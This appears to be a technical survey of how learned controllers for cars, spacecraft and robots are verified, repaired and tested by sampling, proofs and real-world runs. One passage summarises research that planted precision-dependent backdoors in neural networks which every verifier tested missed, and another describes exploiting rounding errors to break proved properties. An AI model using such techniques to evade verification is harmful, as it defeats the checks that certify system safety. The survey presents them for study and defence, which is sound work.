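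The guarantee assumes that each check finishes before the monitor's next observation. If the monitor observes the system every 0.1 seconds, a check's result has to remain valid until the following check finishes, which can be up to 0.2 seconds after the first check began. The monitor therefore looks ahead by 0.2 seconds plus the time the backup needs to act. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, with this lookahead, a positive result is always correct for the time the backup needs.

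In the satellite tests, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. This is encouraging, but the theorem requires every check to finish on time, which an average does not show. Henzinger and colleagues warn that checks may take longer near the border, where the monitor has to examine many pieces. A late result would also be most dangerous there.

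The monitor found violations in the certificate that SEEV had failed to settle in two hours. It found them in 5 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 runs when looking 20 seconds ahead. These are faults in the certificate at states the satellite might have reached, so they do not mean the satellite would have crashed. A short look-ahead causes fewer interruptions, but its warning may come after the system has entered the losing set. With this method, unlike with a full proof, an engineer can't know before a run starts whether it can finish without the backup.

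### Limiting the volume of violations

Another compromise is to accept that the certificate may be wrong at some states, but limit how much of the state space those states fill. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar et al., 2026) does this for systems with continuous random disturbances. Its certificate is never negative, is at most 1 on the initial set and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe set, and falls on average until the system reaches its goal. The certificate's value therefore climbs to $\beta$ with probability at most $1/\beta$, so the system reaches its goal safely with probability at least $1 - 1/\beta$.

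They first developed a method that proves these conditions everywhere by dividing the state space into cells and bounding the network on each. With five state variables, this took about 32 hours and 342,208 cells. For larger systems they train the network as usual, then apply the scenario approach to its last layer: a linear program chooses weights that meet the conditions at $N$ randomly sampled states. With confidence $1-\delta$, the conditions fail on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the sampling distribution if

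$$N \ge \frac{2\big(\ln(1/\delta) + d_v\big)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $d_v$ is the number of weights and biases in the last layer. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula. For a system with ten of them, a million samples and 94 seconds of computing limited the violations to 0.013% of the space, with a one-in-a-billion chance that this limit is wrong.

Without the adjustment of the last layer, at least one sampled state in every case study violated the conditions, so ordinary training alone had not produced any valid certificates.

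For the ten-variable system, the certificate gives a probability of 99.9994% of reaching the goal safely. But Kong and colleagues state that this figure is valid only if the conditions also hold in the region that the sampling could not rule out. The faulty interval in the earlier example filled 0.025% of the safe states, yet every run ended up in it, so the fraction of bad states can be far smaller than the fraction of bad runs.

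A region that fills a tiny fraction of a high-dimensional space can still be wide along every axis. In ten dimensions, a box that fills 0.013% of the space can span 41% of its width along each axis. An engineer can look for violations where they would matter most by also sampling the initial set and the states that simulated runs visit.

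## Controllers both sampled and verified

Kresse and colleagues ran the same controllers from sampled starting states and also tried to prove them safe. The two results agree for some controllers and seem to conflict for others, often because the two tests covered different starting states.

### Car following

Before repair, the five cruise controllers collided with the front car in 12.2% to 33.4% of 1,000 runs each. After repair, none of the 5,000 runs ended in a collision.

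| Controller | Runs with a collision before repair | Runs with a collision after repair | Mean reward before | Mean reward after | Estimated reward of safe runs before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.6% | 0% | 2,440 | 3,943 | 3,959 |
| 2 | 33.4% | 0% | 1,957 | 3,916 | 3,925 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 0% | 3,183 | 3,895 | 3,902 |
| 4 | 29.8% | 0% | 2,091 | 3,798 | 3,815 |
| 5 | 22.1% | 0% | 2,499 | 3,754 | 3,771 |

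The last column is an estimate from the published means and standard deviations. If all safe runs earn about the same reward, and so do all crashes, then safe runs earned

$$R = m + s\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}},$$

where $m$ is the mean reward, $s$ its standard deviation and $q$ the share of runs that crash. These estimates are within 0.5% of the average reward after repair. Nearly all of the extra reward therefore seems to come from avoiding collisions, which cost 2,000 points each, and the repair probably changed little in runs that were already safe.

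After 1,000 safe runs, each repaired controller's failure rate could still be as high as 0.30% at 95% confidence. The proof shows that no start in the initial set leads to a failure, including between control steps and on trips of any length.

If a safety proof is valid, sampled runs from the starts it covers can't strengthen the guarantee, but they can expose a mistake. A collision in one of these runs would mean that the verifier has a bug or that the simulator doesn't follow the equations used in the proof. A thousand safe runs are weak evidence against such a mistake, since a bug may matter only in rare states.

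The proof does not cover about 4% of the closing states from which braking still works. Kresse and colleagues build the initial set from boxes that must not overlap the losing set, so the missing states probably lie along the losing set's edge, where braking slightly too late fails.

Retraining with the tool STLGym also failed to eliminate collisions from starts near this edge. Kresse and colleagues applied STLGym to a separate neural network from Teuber and colleagues, which had collided in 12.7% of 1,000 runs. They retrained it five times and tested each version at ten points during training. All 50 resulting networks collided in at least one run when the test included starts close to the losing set, so Kresse and colleagues didn't attempt a proof.

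The reward may be part of the reason. STLGym's reward at each step was the smallest gap so far, in metres, divided by 100. From a start near the edge, even perfect braking brings the gap close to zero. A run that avoids a crash by 10 centimetres then gets only 0.006 more reward per step than a crash in which the calculated gap falls to −50 centimetres. The network can increase its reward far more by keeping a longer distance in easy runs.

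The comparison with the repaired controllers isn't quite fair because STLGym started from a different type of network and its test deliberately included difficult starts. Some of those starts may also lie in the 4% that the proof leaves out. The result shows that this retraining didn't make the network safe near the edge, but it doesn't show that the repaired controllers would be safe from the same starts.

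### Docking a spacecraft

In the docking task, the spacecraft must stay below a speed limit, which is 0.2 m/s at the docking point and rises by about 0.2 m/s for every 100 metres of distance from it. Kresse and colleagues sampled starting states from a circle with a radius of 130 metres around the docking point and from the initial set used in the proof. In the initial set, each position coordinate is between 70 and 120 metres and the speed along each axis is at most 0.28 m/s. These positions cover only about 7% of the circle.

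The table shows run safety rates before repair. The first three controllers are the cell-based ones that Kresse and colleagues trained, and the fourth is an ordinary neural network from the yearly verification competition.

| Controller | Safe runs from the circle | Safe runs from the initial set | Proof for the initial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | After changing 5 cells |
| 2 | 95.6% | 100% | Without any change |
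| 3 | 96.0% | 75.9% | After changing 3,309 cells |
| Competition network | 95.2% | 100% | None |

Controller 3 looked fairly safe when started from the circle, but it failed from almost a quarter of the sampled starts in the initial set. This may be partly because some starts in that set leave very little room for error. At the corner closest to the docking point, the speed limit is 0.403 m/s and the fastest start has a speed of 0.396 m/s. One second of full thrust along one axis can add 0.083 m/s, so a controller that speeds up there breaks the limit almost at once.

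Controller 2 passed verification without repair, although it had failed in 44 of 1,000 runs from the circle. The results don't conflict, because the proof covers only the initial set. A safety guarantee for the circle would require a new proof, and the 44 failures show that the controller would need repair first.

Controller 1 was safe in every sampled run from both sets, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe until the program had changed five cells. Kresse and colleagues don't establish whether those cells could have caused a real violation. The mean reward stayed at 3.066 after the change.

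The repair of controller 3 may not have fixed its failures in runs that start from the circle. After finding a repair that passes the proof, the program keeps only the changes in cells that the repaired controller can visit from the initial set. Kresse and colleagues give no safety rate from the circle after the repair, and the rise in mean reward from 3.003 to 3.060 isn't enough to tell whether those failures were fixed.

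Knowing which cells the spacecraft can visit also keeps the repair small. A simpler patch would correct every cell from which the spacecraft could break the limit, including cells it never reaches. Kresse and colleagues estimated that this patch would need at least 87,000 to 120,000 extra lookup tables on the chip, while the actual repairs needed 0 to 6,400.

The competition network was as safe as controllers 1 and 2 in the sampled runs from the initial set. The proof may therefore be missing more because ordinary neural networks are hard to verify than because of how this network behaves, though the sampled runs can't rule out a rare failure.

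### Steering around obstacles

In the third task, a car starts in a square one metre wide and has to drive around two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 sampled runs, but the verifier found a possible violation at the third control step. The program then changed 39 of the controller's 40,000 cells, and the new controller passed verification. Hardly any sampled runs had entered some of the changed regions.

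A rare real failure could explain this, since the 1,000 safe runs don't rule one out. The timing of the alarm is also plausible, because a car that kept its initial speed and heading would reach the near edge of the first obstacle after 2.0 to 3.3 seconds, and the controller acts once per second.

Nath, Yin and Chou (2025), in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, found a failure of this kind when they simulated a small drone following a planned path past an obstacle. The drone collided in seven of a million runs, so a test of 1,000 runs would have missed the problem 99.3% of the time. Their computed set of reachable states overlapped the obstacle, which showed without any sampling that a collision might be possible. The overlap alone could have been a false alarm, but the seven collisions showed that the danger was real.

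The alarm for the obstacle car could also be false, even though it remained when the program rechecked it with unmerged boxes and finer time slices. At 1 m/s, the finer slices reduce the extra margin around the car's position from about 10 centimetres to 1 centimetre, but the boxes can still combine positions, headings and speeds that never occur together.

Two further tests could help separate these explanations. The first traces the failing box back to the starts that lead to it and runs the car from many of them. Suppose these starts make up 0.1% of the initial set. A test with 1,000 uniform starts has a 37% chance of including none of them, whereas the new test would place all 1,000 starts among them. A single collision would prove the failure is real. If all 1,000 runs were safe, failures from this part of the set could affect at most 0.0003% of all starts, at 95% confidence.

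The second test cuts these starts into smaller boxes and repeats the proof for each. If every box passes, the original alarm was false. If some still fail and no run collides, the tests don't show whether the alarm was false.

Users of the repaired controller don't need to know which explanation is right, because it is certified safe either way. The answer matters if the original controller is already in use, or if an engineer wants to know whether the 39 changes were necessary.

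### Return and verified safety

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on decision-tree controllers rather than neural networks. A decision tree picks an action through a series of comparisons, such as whether a pole leans more than 3 degrees to the left. The comparisons divide the state space into boxes with one action each, so the results are probably more relevant to the cell-based controllers of Kresse and colleagues than to ordinary networks.

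In one task, the controller balances a pole on a cart. It earns one point per step for up to 500 steps, and a run ends early if the pole tilts too far or the cart leaves the track. The total reward of a run, called its return, is therefore almost exactly the number of safe steps, so return should be as good a proxy for safety here as in any task.

König and colleagues chose six controllers with an average return of at least 490 over 30 runs. They couldn't prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof covered only 27. Another of the six failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A tester would need about 25 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

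VESPA uses failed proofs to generate training data. For the pole, it traces each failing box back ten steps and starts half of the new training runs from the states it finds there, while the other half start as usual. For comparison, König and colleagues ran the same loop with only the usual starts.

| Pole on a cart, average over 48 repairs | Before | After, with starts from failed proofs | After, with usual starts |
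|---|---|---|---|
| Steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Return | 496 | 423 | 477 |

The safety proofs covered more steps after the repair, but the return fell. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training runs stopped after 200 steps, while the return counts up to 500. So the repaired controllers were provably safe for longer at the start of a run but failed more often later. The verifier proved none of them safe for all 200 steps. It ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 repairs, so the true number of safe steps may be higher.

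The other task is a continuous version of the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car starts at rest in a valley and has to reach the hilltop within 200 steps. A proof gives an upper limit on how long the car takes from every starting state, so it also rules out runs that never arrive.

König and colleagues divided the starts into 16,384 small regions. Before repair, they could prove arrival within 200 steps for 55.7% of the regions on average. After up to five rounds of training, they had a proof for every region in 53 of 60 repairs, compared with 46 of 60 when training used only the usual starts. The average return rose from 84 to 92. The 60 repairs began with only six controllers, so they are not 60 independent tests.

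They then checked how many failed proofs were false alarms. For the six original valley controllers, they used larger regions and simulated 1,024 runs from each region without a proof. Of these 2,737 unproved regions, 2,698 (98.6%) had at least one run that arrived late. The other 39 may be false alarms or have failures too rare to appear in the simulations.

For the pole, they took the starting states that led to the first violation and split them into 16 boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every box passed the step at which the original proof had failed, so the alarm at that step was false. The proof failures were therefore mostly premature for the pole, but mostly justified in the other task. Neither result provides much evidence about the obstacle car.

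The 98.6% figure also depends on how often the controllers failed. The original valley controllers failed from many starts, so false alarms were a small share of the failed proofs. A nearly perfect controller could have just as many false alarms but hardly any real failures, so most of its failed proofs would be false alarms.

### Four combinations

If the sampled runs and the proof use the same starts, horizon and equations, there are four possible outcomes.

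| | The proof succeeds | The proof fails |
|---|---|---|
| **No run fails** | The controller is safe from every start in the set, up to the horizon. | It is unknown whether every start is safe. The runs still give an upper limit on the failure rate. |
| **At least one run fails** | There is a mistake in the proof, the simulator or the test. | The controller is unsafe from at least one start in the set. |

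When a controller with a proof fails in a test, an engineer should first check whether the proof and the test covered the same starting states, horizon and equations. For docking controller 2, the discrepancy arose because the failing runs started outside the proof's initial set. If all three match, nobody should rely on the proof until someone finds the mistake.

Some apparent conflicts between sampled safety rates and formal guarantees arise because nobody verified the certificate. Nath and colleagues tested a neural barrier function meant to override dangerous actions, and only 46.4% of 1,000 runs were safe. This result did not contradict a proof, because training had, as usual, enforced the function's conditions only at sampled states.

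If the proof fails and a run from the initial set also fails, a better verifier won't help with the same controller and set. The engineer has to repair the controller or exclude the failing starting states. Excluding them is useful only if the machine can avoid them in service.

When the proof fails but every run is safe, the choice is less clear. The engineer can try the two tests described for the obstacle car, or accept the statistical limit if the application allows some failures. The engineer can also repair the suspicious region anyway, as Kresse and colleagues did, which makes sense if the repair is small and the new controller passes the proof.

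A sampled rate and a certified 100% may also refer to different behaviour. Nath and colleagues used large generative models to plan paths and a small network to follow them. When the small network followed randomly sampled plans, 94.4% of runs were safe with one planner and 81.5% with the other. The certified safety rate was 100% with both planners, but it applied only to selected plans, because the method discards any plan it can't prove safe. Part of the improvement therefore comes from choosing better plans, and the small network did not become safer.

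### Proofs for sampled starts

Controllers that use cameras are especially hard to verify because no simple equation describes what a camera will see. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this by combining sampling with proof in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*. They first train an image generator, a network that turns the vehicle's state and ten extra numbers into a camera image. The extra numbers represent things like lighting and road texture.

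They then draw $N$ starts at random and try to prove for each that the vehicle stays in its lane for $K$ steps, whatever images the generator produces along the way. If $V$ of these proofs succeed, then with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr(\text{safe for } K \text{ steps}) \ge \frac{V}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

This probability concerns only the choice of start. Each proof covers every shadow that the generator can produce, whereas an ordinary test run samples one start and one set of visual conditions, so it may miss a dangerous shadow that appears once in 10,000 drives. If the proof fails for a start, that start counts against the controller even if it is safe, which makes the limit more conservative.

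Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts. At 95% confidence, their formula subtracts 3.0 percentage points, so even if all 2,000 proofs succeeded, the guaranteed probability would be only 97.0%. The Clopper–Pearson formula would give 99.85% for the same result. They report higher guaranteed probabilities for their controllers than for those from three other methods in simulated aircraft taxiing, simulated driving and driving with a small physical car.

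Their training method also resembles repair. It starts with a network that already drives well and adjusts it to make the proofs easier, while a second term in the training objective keeps its actions close to those of the original network.

The guarantee requires independent random starts and known equations of motion. It also assumes that for every real image, the generator can produce one that differs by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$. This assumption is probably the weakest point, because no finite set of images can confirm it for every possible view, and Ma and colleagues give no measured value for $\epsilon$. They trained the generator on 20,000 images for each simulated task, then adapted one to the physical car with 400 images. The images have only 8 by 16 grey pixels, far fewer than a normal camera produces.

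If nothing is uncertain after the start, this approach has little advantage over simulating ordinary runs, because each starting state leads to exactly one run. Simulating that run accurately already shows whether it is safe.

Curcio and colleagues use a proof to help exclude starting states from which no controller could succeed. They calculate, from a simplified linear model of the machine, a region in which a conventional controller can keep it safe. The region is valid only under that model's assumptions, and the calculation doesn't prove anything about the neural network. The evidence for the network comes from sampled runs, and the statistical checks require 459 safe runs in a row.

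### Guaranteed limits on a probability

A verifier can also calculate limits on a safety probability without any statistical uncertainty. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do this for networks whose inputs follow a known normal distribution. Their method cuts the input space into boxes and tries to prove that all outputs from a box are safe, or that all are unsafe. The probability of each box follows directly from the normal distribution. This gives

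$$\sum_{\text{safe boxes}} \Pr(\text{box}) \;\le\; \Pr(\text{safe}) \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{\text{unsafe boxes}} \Pr(\text{box}).$$

For example, suppose a sensor reading is normally distributed around 50 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The verifier proves that the network's output is safe for readings from 48 to 60 metres and unsafe below 47, but proves neither for readings between 47 and 48. The probability of a safe output is then between 97.7% and 99.9%. Splitting the unresolved interval into smaller pieces and verifying each one narrows this range.

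Li and colleagues use random samples to decide where to cut. They look for samples close to the border between safe and unsafe outputs and cut along it, so that large boxes can cover the rest. Poor samples slow the method but can't make the limits wrong.

They tested it on nine networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks were required not to recommend "clear of conflict". The table shows three of the results.

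| Network | Guaranteed range for the safety probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 98.5% to 100% | 47 s |
| 3-1 | 92.3% to 97.2% | 190 s |
| 3-7 | 92.4% to 99.99% | 386 s |

The upper limits can be as informative as the lower ones. For network 3-1, at least 2.8% of inputs provably lead to an unsafe output, with no confidence level needed. Across all nine networks, the ranges were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, compared with 4.6 to 12.0 for ProbStar, an older tool.

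Ordinary sampling would give a much narrower range. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million random inputs are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.14 percentage points at 95% confidence, and a small network can process them very quickly. The proved range is useful mainly to someone who can't accept even a small chance that the limits are wrong, or who wants to know which inputs are safe.

More inputs make the method much less precise. For a network that lands a rocket, with nine inputs instead of five, the ranges were 8 to 65 percentage points wide, and a range of 65 points is almost useless. The guarantee also depends on the normal distribution being correct, and these tests cover only single outputs, not the closed loop.

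The same method of adding probabilities works for a closed loop if the verifier proves that all runs from a box of starting states are safe. For the original valley controllers of König and colleagues, the proved regions guarantee that, on average, at least 55.7% of uniformly distributed starting states lead to the goal within 200 steps. But this lower bound can be very low when proofs are difficult. For the underwater vehicle controller that Lu and colleagues repaired, the 173 proved regions guarantee safety for only 8.65% of uniformly distributed starting states, although sampled runs failed in just 166 of the 2,000 regions.

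Fresh test runs can cover the starts without a proof. If proved regions contain a share $w$ of all starts in service, and test runs limit the failure rate among the remaining starts to $p_{\max}$, the overall limit is

$$p \le (1-w)\,p_{\max}.$$

Suppose proofs cover 90% of the starts and 1,000 runs from the other 10% are all safe. The failure rate is then at most 0.03% at 95% confidence, a tenth of the limit from 1,000 safe runs sampled from all starts. Sampling alone would require about 10,000 safe runs to reach the same limit. The calculation is valid only if $w$ reflects how often each start occurs in service and the tester draws the remaining starts from that same distribution.

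## When the real system differs from the model

Simulated runs and proofs usually rely on the same equations, so their results can match and still be wrong about the real machine. They may also share assumptions about the size of disturbances, sensor accuracy, the delay between a command and its effect, and which dangers to check for.

### A car with weaker brakes

Suppose a cruise controller has a safety proof for a car that brakes at exactly 5 m/s². It is closing on the front car at 20 m/s, coasts until the gap is 41 metres and then brakes fully. Since it needs 40 metres, it avoids a collision by one metre. On a wet road the same car brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 50 metres, so it hits the front car at

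$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 41} \approx 8.5 \text{ m/s}.$$

No number of simulated runs at 5 m/s² would reveal this. The benchmark of Kresse and colleagues is an extreme case, because it assumes braking at 100 m/s². Under that assumption, a gap of 2.1 metres is safe at this speed, but a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from there would crash at 19.5 m/s.

The remedy is to prove safety for every deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s². At each step, the verifier encloses all the states that any value in this range could produce. For example, four seconds of full braking from 20 m/s shrinks the gap by 40 to 48 metres. To pass, a controller has to start braking from this speed at a gap of 50 metres or more, so on a dry road the car stops with at least 10 metres to spare. The initial set also has to exclude starts at this speed with gaps between 40 and 50 metres, even though a car on a dry road could brake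 in time from them. If the range includes ice, where the car brakes at 1 m/s², the required gap is 200 metres.

Other uncertainties add to the gap in the same way. If the brakes respond after a delay $\tau$ and their weakest deceleration is $a_{\min}$, the car needs

$$p > v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}}.$$

| What the proof allows for | Gap needed at a measured closing speed of 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Braking at exactly 5 m/s² | 40 m |
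| Braking at 4 to 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| Also a delay of up to 0.3 seconds | 56 m |
| Also a gap reading up to 2 m too long and a speed reading up to 1 m/s too low | 63.4 m |

The benchmark's front car also never changes speed, so two cars travelling equally fast are safe at any gap above zero. But suppose both are driving at 25 m/s, 10 metres apart, when the front car brakes at 5 m/s². If the rear car brakes equally hard but half a second later, it hits the front car after about four seconds. It would have needed a gap of 12.5 metres to avoid the collision.

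### Imperfect sensors and missing dangers

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, build sensor errors into the proof. The controller $\pi$ receives the true state $x$ plus an error $e$, and the system also experiences a disturbance $d$:

$$\dot{x} = f\big(x,\, \pi(x+e),\, d\big).$$

The verifier searches for the most harmful errors and disturbances within stated bounds. If even these can't bring the system into the unsafe set before the horizon, the starting state is safe. This search is usually too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so the verifier computes the range of actions the network might output for any reading within the bounds and assumes the worst one, which can cause false alarms.

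Lin and colleagues point out that the error bounds can always be made wide enough to cover every error in service, but wider bounds mean more caution. It is hard to know how wide they need to be, because a camera that is accurate to within a metre on every recorded drive may be off by ten metres in fog.

A safety proof covers only the dangers included in the unsafe set, even if its bounds are widened. In Kresse and colleagues' docking task, that set contains only states that break the speed limit, so the proof doesn't rule out a slow collision with debris. An obstacle that appears after deployment requires at least a new local proof.

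### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of most operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ evaluated from left to right gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, the answer is 1.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can break a proved property. They used image classifiers and a verifier that tries to prove that no small change to an image alters its class. They darkened 64 images until the verifier could only just prove this, then searched for tiny changes that exploited the rounding. They tested each image with five ways of computing the network's output, and found an image that violated the proved property in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these 82, 32 came from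 a fast method with larger rounding errors.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted backdoors that depend on how the computer does its arithmetic. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another switched between the same two accuracies on the same type of processor when the number of images per batch changed from 1 to 10. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten missed the backdoor that depends on precision and the hardest of the three that depend on the order of operations. None of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that last backdoor, but another environment could.

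The risk seems much smaller for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates among the test images of three normally trained classifiers and found none at the usual size of image change. Murray then added to the networks huge constants that cancel out almost completely in exact arithmetic, which produced false certificates for 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certified images.

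These three studies tested classifiers, but a rough calculation suggests that rounding is also a minor problem for most controllers. If rounding changes the braking by a millionth of a metre per second squared, the car's position changes by 8 micrometres in four seconds. In the example above, uncertainty about the road surface changed it by 8 metres. Controllers that jump between actions are an exception, because a tiny error near the border between two actions can switch the controller to a completely different one.

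### Making the proof match the computer

A common remedy is sound rounding, in which the verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This accounts for rounding errors in the verifier's own calculation, but it may not cover those of a computer that adds the same numbers in another order. Suppose the verifier adds 512 ones, then adds $2^{24}$ and subtracts it again. Every step is exact in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its lower and upper limits are both 512. A computer that starts with $2^{24}$ and adds the ones one at a time loses each of them to rounding, so it gets 0 after subtracting $2^{24}$.

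Szász and colleagues conclude that this type of verification is sound for a deployed network if the computer always performs operations in the same order and the verifier matches that order, the precision and the rounding rules. Graphics processors often don't guarantee a fixed order. Murray instead proves a limit on how far rounding can move the network's outputs and requires every certificate to have at least that much extra margin. This requirement invalidated few certificates on most of his networks. For a controller, the equivalent would be to widen the computed range of actions by the same limit.

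An engineer can also restrict the network to numbers that are multiples of a fixed step. Jia and Rinard note that if the total rounding error is always less than half a step, rounding the output to the nearest multiple removes the error.

The controllers of Kresse and colleagues are digital circuits that compare each input with fixed thresholds and pass the resulting bits through small lookup tables, without floating-point multiplication. A repair adds a stored whole number to the output in the changed cells and zero everywhere else. The verifier can therefore analyse exactly the function that runs on the chip. The vehicle's motion still involves real numbers, so Kresse and colleagues account for rounding when they calculate it.

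### From simulation to hardware

Curcio and colleagues moved their statistically checked networks from simulation to a real pole on a cart and a real quadrotor without further training. They had trained one version of each network normally and another with random noise in its observations and actions. They compared both with the conventional controller, whose guarantee holds for a linear model. They tested all three with and without a powerful fan blowing at the machine.

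Each test with the cart lasted 20 seconds. The table shows how long the cart took to settle, converted from control steps to seconds. A value of 20 probably means it did not settle in time.

| Starting distance from target | Fan | Conventional controller | Network trained without noise | Network trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | Off | 19.1 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 cm | Off | 20.0 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
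| 28 cm | Off | 19.3 | 18.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 cm | On | 18.4 | 18.2 | 1.4 |
| 20 cm | On | 19.4 | 19.0 | 1.7 |
| 28 cm | On | 2.4 | 20.0 | 1.2 |

The network trained with noise settled fastest in all six tests. The conventional controller's 2.4 seconds looks odd next to its other results, so individual times may vary a lot between runs.

Curcio and colleagues first compared the three controllers in a detailed simulator from the quadrotor's manufacturer, where all three performed about equally well. They then flew the real quadrotor between waypoints in an indoor cage. In these flights, the conventional controller was slower and failed with the fan on. Its mathematical guarantee covered only the linear model, which omitted the fan and other features of the real system. The network trained with noise followed the route most accurately, while the other network was faster but less stable.

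These results are encouraging, but they cover only settling times and tracking errors. Curcio and colleagues give no failure rate for the real machines. Their statistical limit of 1% on the failure rate applies only to the simulator's starting conditions and disturbances, and showing the same limit on hardware would also take 459 runs without a failure.

They also tested whether a larger verified region predicts better performance. They compared networks from the first stage of training with the final networks, whose regions were 6.14 times as large for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. On the cart, the first-stage network trained without noise failed to keep the pole balanced, although it had passed the statistical check for its smaller region. The first-stage network trained with noise kept the pole balanced but was less stable than its final version. For the quadrotor,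 they made this comparison only in the manufacturer's simulator, where neither first-stage network finished the route.

Curcio and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusion that a large verified region is essential for moving a network to hardware. The final networks had also trained for longer and on harder scenarios, so something other than region size may have made them better. One of the small-region networks also worked on the cart. A small verified region is probably a useful warning sign, but they tested only two sizes per machine, which is too few to show how performance depends on size.

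The networks in these hardware tests were newly trained, and Kresse and colleagues tested their repaired controllers only in simulation, so neither study shows how well a repair carries over to a real machine.

### Correcting simulated runs with real ones

A few real runs can correct the error in a large simulated sample. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robots that handle objects. They recreate each real test scene in the simulator, so that every real run has a simulated partner. One version of their estimate is

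$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - S'_i\big),$$

where $S_j$ is the score of simulated run $j$, $Y_i$ is the score of real run $i$, and $S'_i$ is the score of its simulated partner. The second sum measures how much the simulator overstates or understates real performance.

For example, suppose 96% of 10,000 simulated runs are safe. In 50 further scenes, each run both in simulation and on the real system, 47 simulated runs and 44 real runs are safe, so the simulator overestimates the safety rate by 6 percentage points. Subtracting this from 96% gives a corrected estimate of 90%. The real runs alone would give 88%, but these 50 scenes seem to have been slightly harder than average, since only 94% of their simulated runs were safe.

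Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials for similarly tight bounds on performance. Their guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, as long as the score has known limits and the scenes are drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The tester must also choose the scenes for real trials at random. This is a problem for safety tests, because a tester who leaves out the most dangerous scenes to protect the machine will miss the simulator's errors in those scenes.

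How much simulation helps depends on the correlation $\rho$ between real and simulated scores. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a factor chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The variance of the estimate is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\right).$$

With a very large number of simulated runs, 100 real runs are as informative as 526 real runs alone if the correlation between real and simulated scores is 0.9, and as informative as 133 if it is 0.5. Without the factor, a poor simulator can make the estimate less precise than real runs alone. If real and simulated scores have equal variance, this happens whenever the correlation is below 0.5. *X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to real and simulated runs from different scenes by training a model to predict the real scores.

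These methods estimate averages and are much less useful for rare failures. If all the simulated runs and all 50 real runs are safe, the 95% upper confidence limit on the real failure rate is still 5.8%, the same as without a simulator. Luo and colleagues stress that rare extreme outcomes and known types of failure need separate tests.

They also suggest using recorded runs of an earlier controller in place of simulated ones. After a repair, the old controller's runs are already available, but they help little if each run is scored only as safe or unsafe. In the earlier example of 1,000 paired runs, the repair fixed 58 of 60 failures and caused 8 new ones. The correlation between old and new outcomes is only about 0.06, because a successful repair removes most of the failures the two controllers would otherwise share. Using the old runs would therefore reduce the number of new runs needed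 by less than 1%. Scores such as the smallest gap or the time to target may stay more closely correlated, especially after a local patch that leaves most runs unchanged.
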